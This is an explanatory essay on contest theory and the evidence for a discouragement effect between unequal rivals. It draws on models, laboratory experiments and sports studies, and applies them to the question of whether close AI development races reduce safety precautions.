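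The managers ease off by the same amount because the bell curve is symmetrical, so luck is as likely to favour the underdog by 20 sales as the favourite by 20. Drugov and Ryvkin, who treat an ability gap as a head start of this kind, show that effort peaks when rivals are equal, provided the density of luck has a single peak, so that small differences in luck are more common than large ones. The figures of 61 and 14 per cent also depend on quadratic costs. If the cost of effort rose with its cube rather than its square, effort would fall to 78 per cent of its peak at a gap of one standard deviation and 37 per cent at two.

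Lazear and Rosen assumed that effort is easier for the abler worker, instead of giving that worker a head start. An extra unit of output is then still worth the same to both contestants, but the abler one produces more before another unit takes more effort than it is worth.

An employer who knows the managers' abilities can still get the right amount of effort from an uneven pair by widening the pay gap or handicapping the favourite. When one manager has a 20-sale head start, a prize gap of $165,000 would bring both back to 20 sales' worth of effort.

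Matching workers by ability is harder when the employer can't see who is able. Lazear and Rosen show that workers of every ability would rather join the firm with the best colleagues, because the pay there more than makes up for the tougher competition. Workers therefore don't sort themselves into even contests, so firms have to sort them using credentials and past performance.

### More luck, less effort and a gentler slope

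If the managers' luck varies more, an extra sale is less likely to decide the promotion. Doubling the standard deviation from 20 to 40 halves the peak height of the bell curve, so two equal managers each put in about 10 sales' worth of effort instead of 20. To restore the original effort, the employer would have to double the prize gap to $200,000.

But the wider curve also falls more slowly. The table shows each manager's effort, in sales, when the prize gap is $100,000.

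| Favourite's head start | Luck gap with standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 40 | Standard deviation 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 sales | 12.1 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| 40 sales | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 60 sales | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

A head start of 40 sales nearly decides the contest when there is little luck, but it hardly matters when there is a lot, because the underdog could easily overcome it by luck. If luck is normally distributed, effort at any given head start is highest when the standard deviation equals the head start. With more luck than that, extra effort is less likely to affect who wins, and with less, the head start largely settles the result.

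The role of luck is relevant to the fear that a close AI race would be careless. A shrinking lead should add only a little to each developer's effort if nobody can predict who will make the next advance, but it could add a great deal if progress follows spending closely. The model of two countries choosing between a race and a moratorium represents this distinction as the level of technological uncertainty.

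If luck shrinks too far, the managers no longer settle on a definite effort. With a standard deviation of about 13, two equal managers would each put in about 31 sales' worth of effort, at a cost of about $47,000 for an even chance of $100,000. With any less luck, one of them would do better to put in almost nothing and hope to win anyway. Lazear and Rosen noticed this limit and wrote that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor," meaning contests in which each side picks a definite effort. With less luck, the contestants have to randomise their effort, and Baye and colleagues point out that the tournament turns into an all-pay auction as luck vanishes.

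### One family in three forms

The lottery contest is also a tournament with luck. Suppose each company's standing with the council is the logarithm of its effort plus some luck, and the company with the higher standing wins. If the luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell curve with a longer tail on one side, Tullock's formula gives each company's chance of winning. Drugov and Ryvkin use this equivalence to treat the two models as versions of a single model.

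Decisiveness, r, then measures how little luck there is. When r is 1, a difference in luck of one standard deviation changes the odds as much as multiplying one company's effort by six. When r is 5, it changes them only as much as raising that company's effort by 44 per cent. The previous section's shortcut, effort = r × valuation × p × (1 − p), is another form of Lazear and Rosen's condition, because the density of luck at the gap between the two standings is r × p × (1 − p) and the marginal cost of raising effort by a given proportion is the effort itself.

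In the bus contest, a mismatch between the companies reduces their total spending more when luck matters less. Suppose two companies each value the licence at 100, but one gets three dollars' worth of influence for every dollar it spends. When r is 0.5, they spend 23.2 in total, 7 per cent less than the 25 they would spend if they were evenly matched. When r is 1, so that luck matters less, the reduction is 25 per cent. In the all-pay auction, where luck plays no part, it is 67 per cent.

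The three models can be compared fairly by the favourite's chance of winning, since the same advantage produces different odds in each. For example, a company whose dollars count triple wins 75 per cent of the time in the lottery contest and 83 per cent in the all-pay auction. The table shows effort as a share of its level when the rivals are evenly matched. For the all-pay auction and the lottery, the figures are the same whether the favourite is stronger or values winning more, as long as the two companies' valuations add up to the same total.

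| Favourite's chance of winning | All-pay auction | Lottery contest | Tournament with normal luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| 99% | 2% | 4% | 7% |

In the all-pay auction, the lottery and the tournament, effort is highest between equals and almost disappears when the result is nearly certain. The all-pay auction is the most sensitive to a small advantage. The order of the other two depends on how effort is measured. The tournament column measures it by sales, which gives 80 per cent for a favourite who wins three times in four. Measuring the burden on managers of making those sales would give 63 per cent, which is below the lottery's figure.

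The three contests also differ in how the favourite responds as the gap widens. In the tournament with a head start, both sides ease off together. In the all-pay auction with unequal valuations, the favourite eases off as soon as the underdog's valuation drops, and the underdog often does not bid at all. In a lottery contest, a favourite that is ahead because it values the prize more may put in more effort than either company would in an even match with the same combined valuation, even though total effort falls.

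## Is it always true that inequality lowers effort?

In the lottery contest, raising the favourite's valuation from 150 to 200 widened the gap but raised total effort from 37.5 to 40. Economists have tended to treat such cases as exceptions. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2023), in *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants*, call the fall in performance from inequality a well-known theoretical result and mention the counterexamples in a footnote. Drugov and Ryvkin, in a paper circulated in 2020 and published in 2025, argue instead that economists have no general theoretical reason to expect a discouragement effect, at least in single-round contests.

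### When only relative strength matters

Drugov and Ryvkin classify contests by whether two equal rivals change their effort when both become stronger by the same amount. If the councillors come to trust both bus companies more, so that every dollar from either one counts double, neither company has a reason to spend more, because only relative strength matters in that contest. If the licence instead becomes twice as valuable to both companies, both spend twice as much, so absolute strength matters in that case.

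In the first kind of contest, the effort of equal rivals doesn't depend on how strong they are, so we can compare unequal rivals with a single baseline. Even then, inequality can raise or lower total effort. It raises total effort in one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples, a tournament.

The prize in this tournament is worth 1, and an effort of e costs half of e squared. Each unit of the favourite's effort produces t1 ÷ t2 units of output and each unit of the underdog's produces t2 ÷ t1, where t1 and t2 are their strengths. The higher output wins after luck, and the difference in luck is equally likely to take any value between −½ and ½. The favourite's chance of winning is therefore

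½ + (t1 ÷ t2) × e1 − (t2 ÷ t1) × e2

An extra unit of effort always adds t1 ÷ t2 to the favourite's chance of winning, whatever the underdog does, and its marginal cost is e1. The favourite therefore settles on an effort of t1 ÷ t2. By the same reasoning the underdog settles on t2 ÷ t1, and

total effort = t1 ÷ t2 + t2 ÷ t1

The rivals' combined effort is 2 when they are equally strong and more than 2 when they are not. If the favourite were twice as strong as the underdog, its effort would rise from 1 to 2 and the underdog's would fall from 1 to ½, for a total of 2½.

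Here, unlike in the sales managers' tournament, every amount of luck is equally likely, so the gap does not reduce the value of an extra unit of output.

With these numbers, though, the example barely works. The favourite becomes certain to win when it is about 13 per cent stronger, and total effort is then less than 1 per cent higher than between equals. If the favourite is 10 per cent stronger, the underdog spends 0.41 for a 12 per cent chance of winning 1, so it would do better to spend nothing. Drugov and Ryvkin assume that both sides stay in the contest.

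More luck solves both problems. If the difference in luck can take any value between −2 and 2, equal rivals each exert 0.25. A favourite that is twice as strong exerts 0.5 and the underdog 0.125, so total effort rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The favourite wins 73 per cent of the time, and the underdog still expects a net gain.

The result also depends on the two multipliers being reciprocals, such as 2 and ½. If they were 1.5 and 0.5, total effort would be the same as between equals. Inequality lowers total effort in one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples, where the multipliers always add up to 2 and cost rises with the cube of effort.

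Drugov and Ryvkin show that, when only relative strength matters, a small gap generally makes one side try harder by as much as the other eases off, whereas in the usual story both ease off. Both sides can ease off only in the special case where neither changes its effort at all when the gap first opens. This is the knife-edge case described earlier, the lottery contest with unequal strength and its tournament equivalent. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* reports a laboratory test of the effect using the lottery version.

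### Unequal compared with what?

When two rivals value the prize differently, there is no single pair of equals to compare them with, because equal rivals exert more effort the more they value the prize. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that, in this kind of contest, an unequal pair always exerts the same total effort as some pair of equals, whose shared valuation is a kind of average of the unequal pair's valuations. The type of average depends on the contest.

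For the lottery contest it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. Total effort is half of it:

v1 × v2 ÷ (v1 + v2) = ½ × harmonic mean of v1 and v2

If the licence is worth 300 to one bus company and 60 to the other, they spend 50 in total, the same as two companies that each value it at 100, because the harmonic mean of 60 and 300 is 100. If the valuations are 100 and 300, they spend 75, which is 50% more than the equal pair at 100. But two companies that each valued the licence at 200, the ordinary average of 100 and 300, would spend 100. Whether the unequal pair spends more or less than an equal pair therefore depends on which equal pair we compare it with.

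In the first row of the table, two companies each value the licence at 100. In all the other rows, the favourite values it twice as highly as the underdog and has a two-thirds chance of winning a lottery contest.

| What stays the same as the gap opens | Value to favourite and underdog | Total, lottery contest | Total, all-pay auction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gap | 100 and 100 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
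| Favourite's value | 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Sum of the values | 133 and 67 | 44.4 | 50.0 |
| Product of the values | 141 and 71 | 47.1 | 53.0 |
| Harmonic mean of the values | 150 and 75 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Underdog's value | 200 and 100 | 66.7 | 75.0 |

In the lottery contest, a gap of two to one can reduce total effort by a third, leave it unchanged or raise it by a third. Drugov and Ryvkin show that this is typical of contests where the absolute level matters. For essentially every average that economists commonly use, one way of widening the gap lowers total effort and another raises it.

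When contestants differ only in their costs, holding the harmonic mean constant means holding their average cost constant. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to both companies and an hour of lobbying costs each of them 1. Now suppose the cost falls to 0.5 for one company and rises to 1.5 for the other, so the average is still 1. The favourite lobbies for 37.5 hours and the underdog for 12.5, a total of 50 hours, the same as when their costs were equal. But each company now spends only 18.75, so the inequality lowers total spending from 50 to 37.5 without lowering total hours.

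In the lottery contest, dividing the same combined head start unequally also leaves total effort unchanged, as long as neither side's head start is too large. Suppose each company's past favours to the town count as 10 of lobbying. Each then spends 15, for a total of 30. If one company has all 20 and the other has none, the favourite spends 5 and the underdog spends 25. The total is still 30, and the odds are still even because the underdog makes up the whole difference. In the sales managers' tournament, by contrast, a head start made both sides reduce their effort.

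### Where the fall is real

Economists who defend the standard result can reply that they never meant to compare 100 against 300 with 100 against 100, because that change widens the gap but also makes the licence worth more to one of the companies. In *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, Barbieri and Serena (2022) state the result for a single lottery contest on the condition that the sum of the two valuations stays the same.

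Drugov and Ryvkin's argument gives this reply some support. They split any move away from equality into a change in the average and a widening of the gap around it, and count only the widening as inequality. But their test allows any change in which one side at first gains what the other loses, including changes that hold the product or the harmonic mean constant. These changes are nearly the same when the gap is small but differ more as it widens.

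The right comparison therefore depends on the question. If the question is how evenly to divide a fixed prize, the comparison should hold the total constant, and inequality then lowers total effort in the lottery contest. If the leader has come to value winning more and the underdog has not changed, the comparison should hold the underdog's valuation constant, and total effort in the same contest rises.

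In the all-pay auction, the answer depends less on which contests are compared. A contest between companies that value the licence at 100 and 300 draws total bids of 66.7 on average, compared with 100 when both value it at 100. The total falls whenever the favourite's valuation rises, the underdog's falls, or both. Drugov and Ryvkin leave this auction out because they study only contests in which both sides settle on a definite effort. The case for discouragement is therefore stronger when the contest is very decisive.

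Drugov and Ryvkin accept that a model that predicts discouragement may fit reality best, and that discouragement may have psychological causes that the standard models leave out. But they object to treating it as a theoretical reason for making every contest more equal.

### Should a designer always level the field?

A designer who can weight the contestants' efforts can change how unequal the contest is. In *On the optimal design of biased contests*, Fu and Wu (2020) study such a designer in lottery-type contests where extra effort never becomes easier or more productive. They first work out what chance of winning the designer would like each contestant to have, then find the weights that produce those chances.

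With two contestants, the designer gets the most total effort by making the odds even, whatever the exact link between effort and influence. This is the strongest result in favour of levelling the field. Weighting each contestant's effort always works at least as well as giving one of them a flat head start, because weights can produce the same odds while drawing more effort from the contestant who would have had the head start.

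With a third contestant, equal chances may no longer bring out the most effort. Suppose three bus companies value the licence at 120, 100 and 80. In an ordinary lottery contest they spend 64.9 in total. If the council weights their spending so that each wins a third of the time, they spend 66.7. By Fu and Wu's formula, the council does best by giving them chances of about 36, 34 and 30 per cent, which raises the total to 66.9. The company that values the licence most gets a slightly better chance because it responds to the extra chance by spending more than the others would.

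In this example the best rule beats full levelling by only about 0.3 per cent, but in other contests the designer may have to favour the strong outright. Fu and Wu analyse a contest between ten contestants who value the prize at 2.9, 2.8 and so on down to 2.0. When decisiveness is 1, the designer gives the weakest contestant the largest weight, about 23 per cent more than the strongest. When decisiveness is 0.9, the seventh strongest gets the largest weight. When it is 0.4, the strongest contestant's weight is more than three times the weakest's.

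Each contestant's chance of winning is the same under all three rules. When decisiveness is low, a strong contestant's extra effort does little to improve its odds, so the contestants' chances end up closer together than the designer wants. The designer has to favour strong contestants to spread those chances out.

Unequal contestants may also compete on several fronts at once, as Apple and Samsung did in their patent lawsuits. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) shows how an organiser can get the most effort from such contestants while applying the same rules to both sides. The organiser gives the whole prize to whoever wins more battles by a set margin, and otherwise splits it equally. The more unequal the contestants are, the larger the margin should be, because the favourite then has to win by more to take the whole prize and the underdog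 can still get half.

### Contests with several rounds

Equal rivals rarely stay equal in a contest with more than one round. Barbieri and Serena study a best-of-three contest in which each match is a lottery contest and the first player to win two matches takes the prize. With a prize of 100, two equal players spend a total of 32.8 on the first match. The winner then needs one more win and the loser needs two, so the leader has 75 at stake in the second match and the laggard only 25. They spend a total of 18.8 on that match, and the leader wins it three times in four. Otherwise they play a third match, in which each has 100 at stake and they spend a total of 50.

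Expected total effort over the whole contest is therefore 64.1, compared with 75 if two equal players fought all three matches at once. Economists call this loss the momentum effect, because an early win makes later wins more likely and the contest less close.

An organiser can remove the effect, and get the most effort, by keeping the contest level at every stage. This means counting each unit of the laggard's effort in the second match as three, so that the players have an even chance in every match. They put less effort into the first match, 18.8 instead of 32.8, because losing it matters less, but they reach the third match half the time, and expected total effort rises to 68.8.

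But the organiser may have to fix the advantages before the first match, as a league does when it decides who plays at home. Barbieri and Serena find that total effort from two equal players is then highest when one has a large advantage in the first match and the other has smaller advantages in the second and third. The player favoured in the first match is more likely to win it but is then at a disadvantage in the second, so the two reach a deciding match about 41 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they are treated equally.

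Unequal treatment raises expected total effort only slightly, from 64.1 to about 65.8, and the players' overall chances of winning stay close to even, at about 49 and 51 per cent. If decisiveness is below about 0.8, the momentum effect is weak enough that treating the players equally in every match is best again. So unequal treatment raises effort here only because it keeps the contest open for longer.

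Drugov and Ryvkin think that whether laggards get discouraged in later rounds also depends on the details of the model. If each round is an all-pay auction with no prize of its own, a contestant may give up as soon as it falls behind. If losing the whole contest carries its own penalty and the contestants care less about the future than the present, the laggard may instead try hard to avoid defeat. An AI developer that dreads a rival's victory may be closer to the second case.

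### Which effort matters for safety?

A designer who wants more effort usually means total effort. But a contest that lowers the total may make one side try harder, as the favourite does in the lottery contest between companies that value the licence at 150 and 50.

The winner of an unequal contest may also try almost as hard as the winner of an equal one. In that contest the winner's expected effort, which is each side's effort weighted by its chance of winning, is 23.4, only a little below the 25 between equals, because the favourite usually wins. Fu and Wu show that an organiser who cares only about the winner's effort, such as a firm choosing its next chief executive, should keep only the two strongest contestants in play and leave the stronger one ahead. For valuations of 150 and 50, the winner's expected effort is highest, at 26.4, when the organiser levels the contest only partly,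 so that the favourite wins about 61 per cent of the time.

These figures don't show how much a contestant has left for anything else. For an AI developer, that amount depends on its resources as well as its effort. Suppose two developers have 120 units of computing power between them, which they can use for capability or safety, and compete in the same lottery contest. The table gives the percentage of its computing power that each developer puts into capability.

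| Contest | Favourite | Underdog | Expected winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values of 100 each, 60 units of computing power each | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Values of 150 and 50, with 80 and 40 units | 35% | 23% | 32% |
| Values of 150 and 50, with 100 and 20 units | 28% | 47% | 33% |

Total capability effort is 37.5 in both unequal contests. When the weaker developer has 40 units, both developers have a larger share left for safety than equal rivals would. When it has only 20, it puts nearly half of them into capability, which leaves it a smaller share for safety than either equal rival has, even though its effort has dropped from 25 to 9.4.

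If more powerful systems need proportionately more safety work, the share of its own resources that each developer spends on capability matters most for safety. With winner-only risk, only the winner's share matters, and it is lower in both unequal contests. With shared risk, a small laggard that spends nearly half of its computing power on catching up could endanger everyone.

Total effort can still affect safety by changing the speed of the race. In Gan's model, a slower race leaves more time for safety research. Companies in the model can also use their computing power to serve customers, so using a smaller share of it for capabilities makes more safety work possible but does not guarantee it.

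## Do real competitors slacken when the match is uneven?

In laboratory contests, the weaker side usually eases off when the match becomes uneven, but the stronger side often doesn't, and sometimes total effort does not fall. Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence comes from sport, where a dominant athlete seems to discourage rivals in some events and spur them on in others.

### People spend too much

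In a typical contest experiment, each participant receives some money, decides how much to spend on the chance of winning a prize, and keeps the rest. The experimenter sets the prize, the decisiveness and each side's advantage, and can therefore calculate the equilibrium in advance and compare it with what people do. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) explain in *Experimental Research on Contests* that economists rely on experiments because effort is hard to observe elsewhere. In a war, an election or a patent race, outsiders may learn who won but not how hard each side tried, and data on costs and abilities are often private.

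Participants usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Across the Tullock contests that Sheremeta (2013) reviewed, the median overspending was 72 per cent. At that rate, two equal bus companies competing for a licence worth 100 would spend 43 each instead of 25. Using pooled data from 30 of these contests, Chowdhury and Marini (2024) found in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* that overspending rises with the number of contestants. It also rises and then falls as participants' starting money increases.

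Overspending is less common in some other kinds of contest. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee find it in all-pay auctions with more than two bidders, but not consistently in those with two. In rank-order tournaments, average effort has been close to the predicted level since the first experiment, which Bull, Schotter and Weigelt ran in 1987. One possible reason is that a contestant can win a tournament by luck without any effort, whereas a contestant who spends nothing in a lottery contest has no chance against a rival who spends anything.

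Economists have suggested many causes of overspending, including mistakes, impulsiveness, a wish to finish ahead of the other person and enjoyment of winning. The cause matters because some causes would hide the effect of inequality. Suppose the bus companies' managers value winning itself at 72, on top of whatever the licence is worth to them. Two equal companies then spend 43 each, in line with the laboratory median. The table shows what happens when the companies are unequal.

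| Lottery contest | Total effort if only the licence matters | Total effort if winning is worth an extra 72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both value the licence at 100 | 50.0 | 86.0 |
| Values of 150 and 50 | 37.5 | 78.7 |
| Values of 100 each, but the favourite's dollars count triple | 37.5 | 64.5 |

When the companies value the licence differently, enjoyment of winning reduces the fall in total effort from 25 per cent to about 8 per cent. It adds the same amount to both valuations, so the favourite values winning less than twice as much as the underdog does, rather than three times as much. When the companies differ only in strength, the fall remains 25 per cent. Random mistakes would shrink the measured effect in both cases, because people who choose at random spend the same on average whoever they face.

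Participants in the same position also spend very different amounts, which makes small differences hard to detect. Even so, *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), an earlier survey with the same title as the 2024 one, lists the discouragement effect among the predictions that experiments support despite overspending.

### Unequal pairs in the laboratory

Chowdhury and colleagues' 2023 survey of unequal contests describes an experiment by Hart and co-authors (2015) in which the same people played equal and unequal contests. When the players valued the prize differently, total effort did not differ significantly from total effort in equal contests. When they had different budgets, total effort fell.

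A small budget can lower total effort without discouraging anyone, though. If two players value a prize at 100 and one has only 10 to spend, the poorer one spends all 10 and the richer one does best to spend 21.6. The total drops from 50 to 31.6, but the poorer player would have spent about 25 if they could. Unequal valuations can also have a small effect. In the lottery contest, valuations of 120 and 80 lower predicted total effort by only 4 per cent, which an experiment could easily miss.

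March and Sahm (2017), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested the discouragement effect in a laboratory lottery contest between players of unequal ability, who should, in theory, both ease off equally. The weaker players cut their effort, at least when the prize was high, but the stronger players' effort did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

March and Sahm explain this by disappointment, the bad feeling people have when they get less than they expected. In a simple version, a contestant who loses suffers an extra loss equal to half the winnings it expected. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides and each of the favourite's dollars counts as one and a half. Without disappointment, both would spend 24, slightly less than the 25 each would spend if they were evenly matched. With it, the favourite spends 25.5 and the underdog 17.5. The favourite expects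 to win and pays a little more to avoid a painful loss, while the underdog has less reason to raise its own hopes. If the favourite's dollars count triple, both spend less, with the favourite at 15.8 and the underdog at 7.4. March and Sahm suggest that a designer should avoid telling contestants about large gaps between them.

Fallucchi and co-authors (2021) compared unequal budgets, abilities and valuations of the prize in a two-player lottery contest, with numbers chosen so that all three should have affected total effort similarly. But total effort was highest when abilities were unequal, higher even than when players were equal. Stronger players spent about the same across conditions. Weaker players spent less than evenly matched players when they had a smaller budget or valued the prize less, but more when they had lower ability.

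This contradicts March and Sahm's result for weaker players. Enjoyment of winning cannot explain it, since that enjoyment does not change the predicted fall when one side is stronger. Perhaps the weaker players saw low ability as a handicap they could make up by spending more, whereas a low valuation gave them less reason to spend. The 2024 survey by Chowdhury and colleagues cites all three experiments as evidence that discouragement affects weaker contestants more than stronger ones. That is a fair summary except for the weaker players in Fallucchi's ability condition, who were not discouraged.

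Inequality can also fail to lower spending in contests with more people and more stages. Hoertnagl, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2023) analysed two-stage contests in which some contestants had high costs of effort and others low costs. In an experiment on such contests, mixed groups of four spent a larger share of the prize than groups of equals, although standard theory predicts that mixed groups will spend less on average. The experiment did support another prediction, that groups with only high-cost contestants would spend the same share of the prize as groups with only low-cost contestants.

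Theory predicts the sharpest fall in effort in the all-pay auction, and Llorente-Saguer and colleagues used it to test two remedies, a cap on bids and a rule that favours the weaker side in a tie. A cap stops the favourite from outbidding the underdog. Suppose two companies value the licence at 150 and 50, and the council refuses any bid above 24 and tosses a coin if the bids are equal. By bidding 24, the underdog gets an even chance of winning a licence it values at 50. That chance is worth 25, so it bids the full 24, and so does the favourite. Their total is 48, compared with 33.3 without a cap. *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016) reports that both remedies significantly reduced the discouragement effect in the laboratory. People bid more once they had a better chance, which supports the usual account of why an underdog gives up.

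Other experiments use real work instead of money. Gill and Prowse (2012) had two people compete at a task in turn and let the second see the first's score. The second worked less hard when that score was high. Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2013) ran a tournament for schoolchildren and found that helping the disadvantaged group improved overall performance and gave that group a fairer share of the wins.

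The discouragement story predicts that underdogs will ease off and favourites will follow. Taken together, the experiments suggest that underdogs often do ease off, but favourites do not reliably follow. If a leading AI developer behaved like these favourites, a wider lead would slow the laggard but leave the leader's own capability effort about the same. The developer most likely to win would then have no more to spare for safety than in a close race.

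### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

In the best-known field study, *Quitters Never Win* (2011), the economist Jennifer Brown asked whether professional golfers play worse when Tiger Woods is in the tournament. She used panel data, which follow the same players through many tournaments, to compare golfers' scores with and without Woods in the field. The data cover 1999 to 2010, according to PsyPost's *Tiger Woods superstar status hobbled the competition*. When Woods played, other golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The tournament difference is less than a third of one per cent of the roughly 288 strokes that four rounds take on a typical course, but a single stroke can be worth a lot of prize money.

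The pattern of the effect fits the theory. An earlier version of the paper found the 0.8-stroke difference among higher-skill players and none among lower-skill ones, according to the abstract quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*. Woods's presence sharply reduces the chances of a golfer who might otherwise have won, but makes little difference to those of a golfer who was never going to win. The effect also grew when Woods was on a winning streak and disappeared when he was in a slump. Those changes are hard to explain by anything that stays the same whenever he plays, such as larger crowds.

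Brown also looked at whether the golfers were taking more risks and found no evidence that they were. A player who is likely to lose may gamble on difficult shots, which could raise the average score without any loss of effort.

According to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011), Woods earned $54.5 million on the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit, between 1999 and 2006. Brown calculated that he would have earned $48.4 million, about 11 per cent less, if his rivals had played as well against him as they did without him.

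The weak point of any such comparison is that Woods chose where to play, so the tournaments he entered may differ from the others in ways besides his presence. If he preferred difficult courses, everyone's scores would be worse at those tournaments, and comparing the same golfers across events would not remove the problem. A study has to adjust for the course and the conditions, and its answer can depend on how it does so.

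Other economists later re-examined Brown's study, argued that its empirical design was flawed, and found no evidence of a superstar effect after adjusting the design. Several other studies, including work on professional golf in Japan, support Brown's finding. Still, the disputed study is the central case in the field literature, and a difference of 0.8 strokes is small enough that reasonable changes in method could remove it.

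### Other sports

Studies of other sports have had mixed results. In their list of field studies on how strong athletes affect their rivals, Drugov and Ryvkin cite Brown's negative effect in golf and a negative effect in chess, which Bilen and Matros reported in 2020. But Hill found that strong athletes improve their rivals' performance in sprinting and, in a separate paper, in track and field. Yamane and Hayashi also found a positive effect in swimming.

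The difference may come from how these events work. Sprinters and swimmers race side by side, so a faster rival gives them someone to chase. Golfers can know that Woods is likely to win without playing near him. A race also covers a fixed distance, and a runner who has trained for months gains little by saving energy in the last twenty metres. A golf tournament takes four days of concentration, which leaves more room for effort to slip. These explanations are plausible, but the direction of the results alone cannot confirm them.

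Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) found that less skilled programmers performed worse in software contests when stars were present. In golf, Brown found the effect among the better players. Both findings could hold if a star's presence mainly discourages competitors whose chances it affects, and if the less skilled programmers still had chances that a star could reduce. Otherwise the findings conflict on which competitors are discouraged.

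Chowdhury and colleagues' 2023 survey covers more evidence from sport, most of which supports the discouragement effect. Sunde (2009) concluded from tennis tournaments that a wider gap between players discourages underdogs more than favourites, which is also the usual result in laboratory experiments. Franke (2012) found that amateur golfers perform better when the rules level the contest. This is useful evidence because a golf handicap changes only the scoring, so it cannot improve anyone's play directly. In horse racing, Brown and Chowdhury (2017) found that putting extra weight on the favourites makes the other horses more likely to win, but this would happen even if no horse or jockey tried harder, because the weight slows the favourites.

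Tennis also offers a test of the momentum effect described earlier. In theory, two players who have each won one set of a best-of-three match should be level again. Malueg and Yates (2010) found that players in professional matches did have equal chances in the third set. This suggests that early winners gain from having more to play for, because a lasting effect on confidence or morale would probably have carried into the third set. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2013) reached a similar conclusion from best-of-three lottery contests in the laboratory.

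### Why a score is a poor measure of effort

All of the field studies observe performance and infer effort from it. In a contest between two players, this inference can fail completely. In the lottery contest where each of the favourite's dollars counts as three, the favourite wins three times in four, and would win just as often if neither side eased off. A researcher who saw only who won could not tell whether the players had eased off, even though easing off lowers total effort by a quarter.

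Golf scores and race times avoid this problem because they measure each competitor separately, but worse results don't necessarily mean less effort. A golfer who plays worse against Woods may be trying just as hard but feeling more nervous. Trying harder can even worsen a golfer's score, because golf rewards a relaxed swing.

Chess grandmasters create difficult positions, where their opponents make more mistakes however hard they think. A computer can grade every move, so chess provides a much fuller record than tennis, but the grades reflect both the player's effort and the difficulty of the position. The opponent's strength can also change a player's strategy. An underdog may choose a quiet opening and hope for a draw, which makes it hard to judge that player's effort from the moves.

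Laboratory experiments avoid these difficulties because the effort is the money spent. But in most of them participants only choose a number, and someone who types in 40 instead of 20 does not get tired. Real-effort experiments are more like actual work, but they bring back the problem of separating effort from ability.

### From golfers to companies

Almost none of this evidence comes from competition between companies. When her study appeared, Brown advised sales managers and law firms to consider how a star recruit would affect everyone else. Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) likewise uses the research to warn managers who motivate staff through internal competition. Both lessons concern individuals competing inside one firm, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, where a person's ability is largely fixed during the contest.

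Unlike a golfer facing Woods, a company that falls behind can raise money and hire people, so its budget may change with its position in the race. If investors pull out, it will spend less even if its managers are just as determined, like the poorer player in the contest with unequal budgets. If they invest more because they think it can catch up, it may spend more than it did when it was level. Neither can happen in an experiment where each participant starts with a fixed sum and cannot borrow.

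Companies also compete for much longer and for far larger prizes. Larger stakes might make them calculate more carefully than people spending an experimenter's money, which would bring their behaviour closer to equilibrium. Practice reduces overspending when participants repeat the same laboratory contest. But in some experiments with longer, connected contests, such as a tug-of-war, the gap between actual and predicted spending did not shrink over time. A race to build advanced AI looks more like a tug-of-war than like the same lottery played twenty times. The simulated AI race described earlier does not provide the missing evidence, because it recorded whether lagging participants chose unsafe development, not how much effort they made.

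The closest laboratory parallel is probably a patent race that Silipo ran in 2005. He varied how far apart the two contestants started and how much the patent was worth, and he let them cooperate. Pairs that did not cooperate behaved much as the theory of patent races predicts, with the trailing contestant tending to give up once the leader was far enough ahead. Many pairs did cooperate, though, mostly when they started level. With a low-value patent, cooperation usually broke down as the contestants neared the finish.

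This complicates the worry about close races. Equality gave Silipo's contestants a reason to compete hard, but it also made it easier for them to agree not to. The standard models leave out such agreements because they assume that each side chooses its effort independently. The same may not hold for AI developers. Silipo's pairs had no third competitor to worry about, and a developer that slows down by agreement has to trust that its rivals are doing the same.

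## Does a close rival reduce safety when only the winner's system is dangerous?

In most of the contests so far, trying too hard costs a contestant money and harms nobody else. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, published as a technical report in 2013 and a journal article in 2016, a developer can try harder only by taking fewer precautions.

Several developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each starts with a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down one for one:

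score = capability − safety

The developer with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the developer's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster three times in ten.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A developer that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity. At an enmity of 0.8 it gets 0.2, so it regards the rival's success as 80 per cent as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a losing developer's carelessness harms nobody.

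The score formula puts capability and safety on the same scale, so the runner-up could erase a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of full precautions.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose every developer knows every other's capability, and the leader settles on some level of safety. To overtake it, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below the leader's safety minus the lead. Its expected payoff from winning is then about that much. If it stays behind, it gets 1 minus its enmity whenever the leader's AI succeeds. Overtaking pays if

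leader's safety − lead > (1 − enmity) × leader's safety

which simplifies to enmity × leader's safety > lead. The safest the leader can be without inviting the runner-up to overtake is therefore

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

or 1, if the lead is larger than the enmity.

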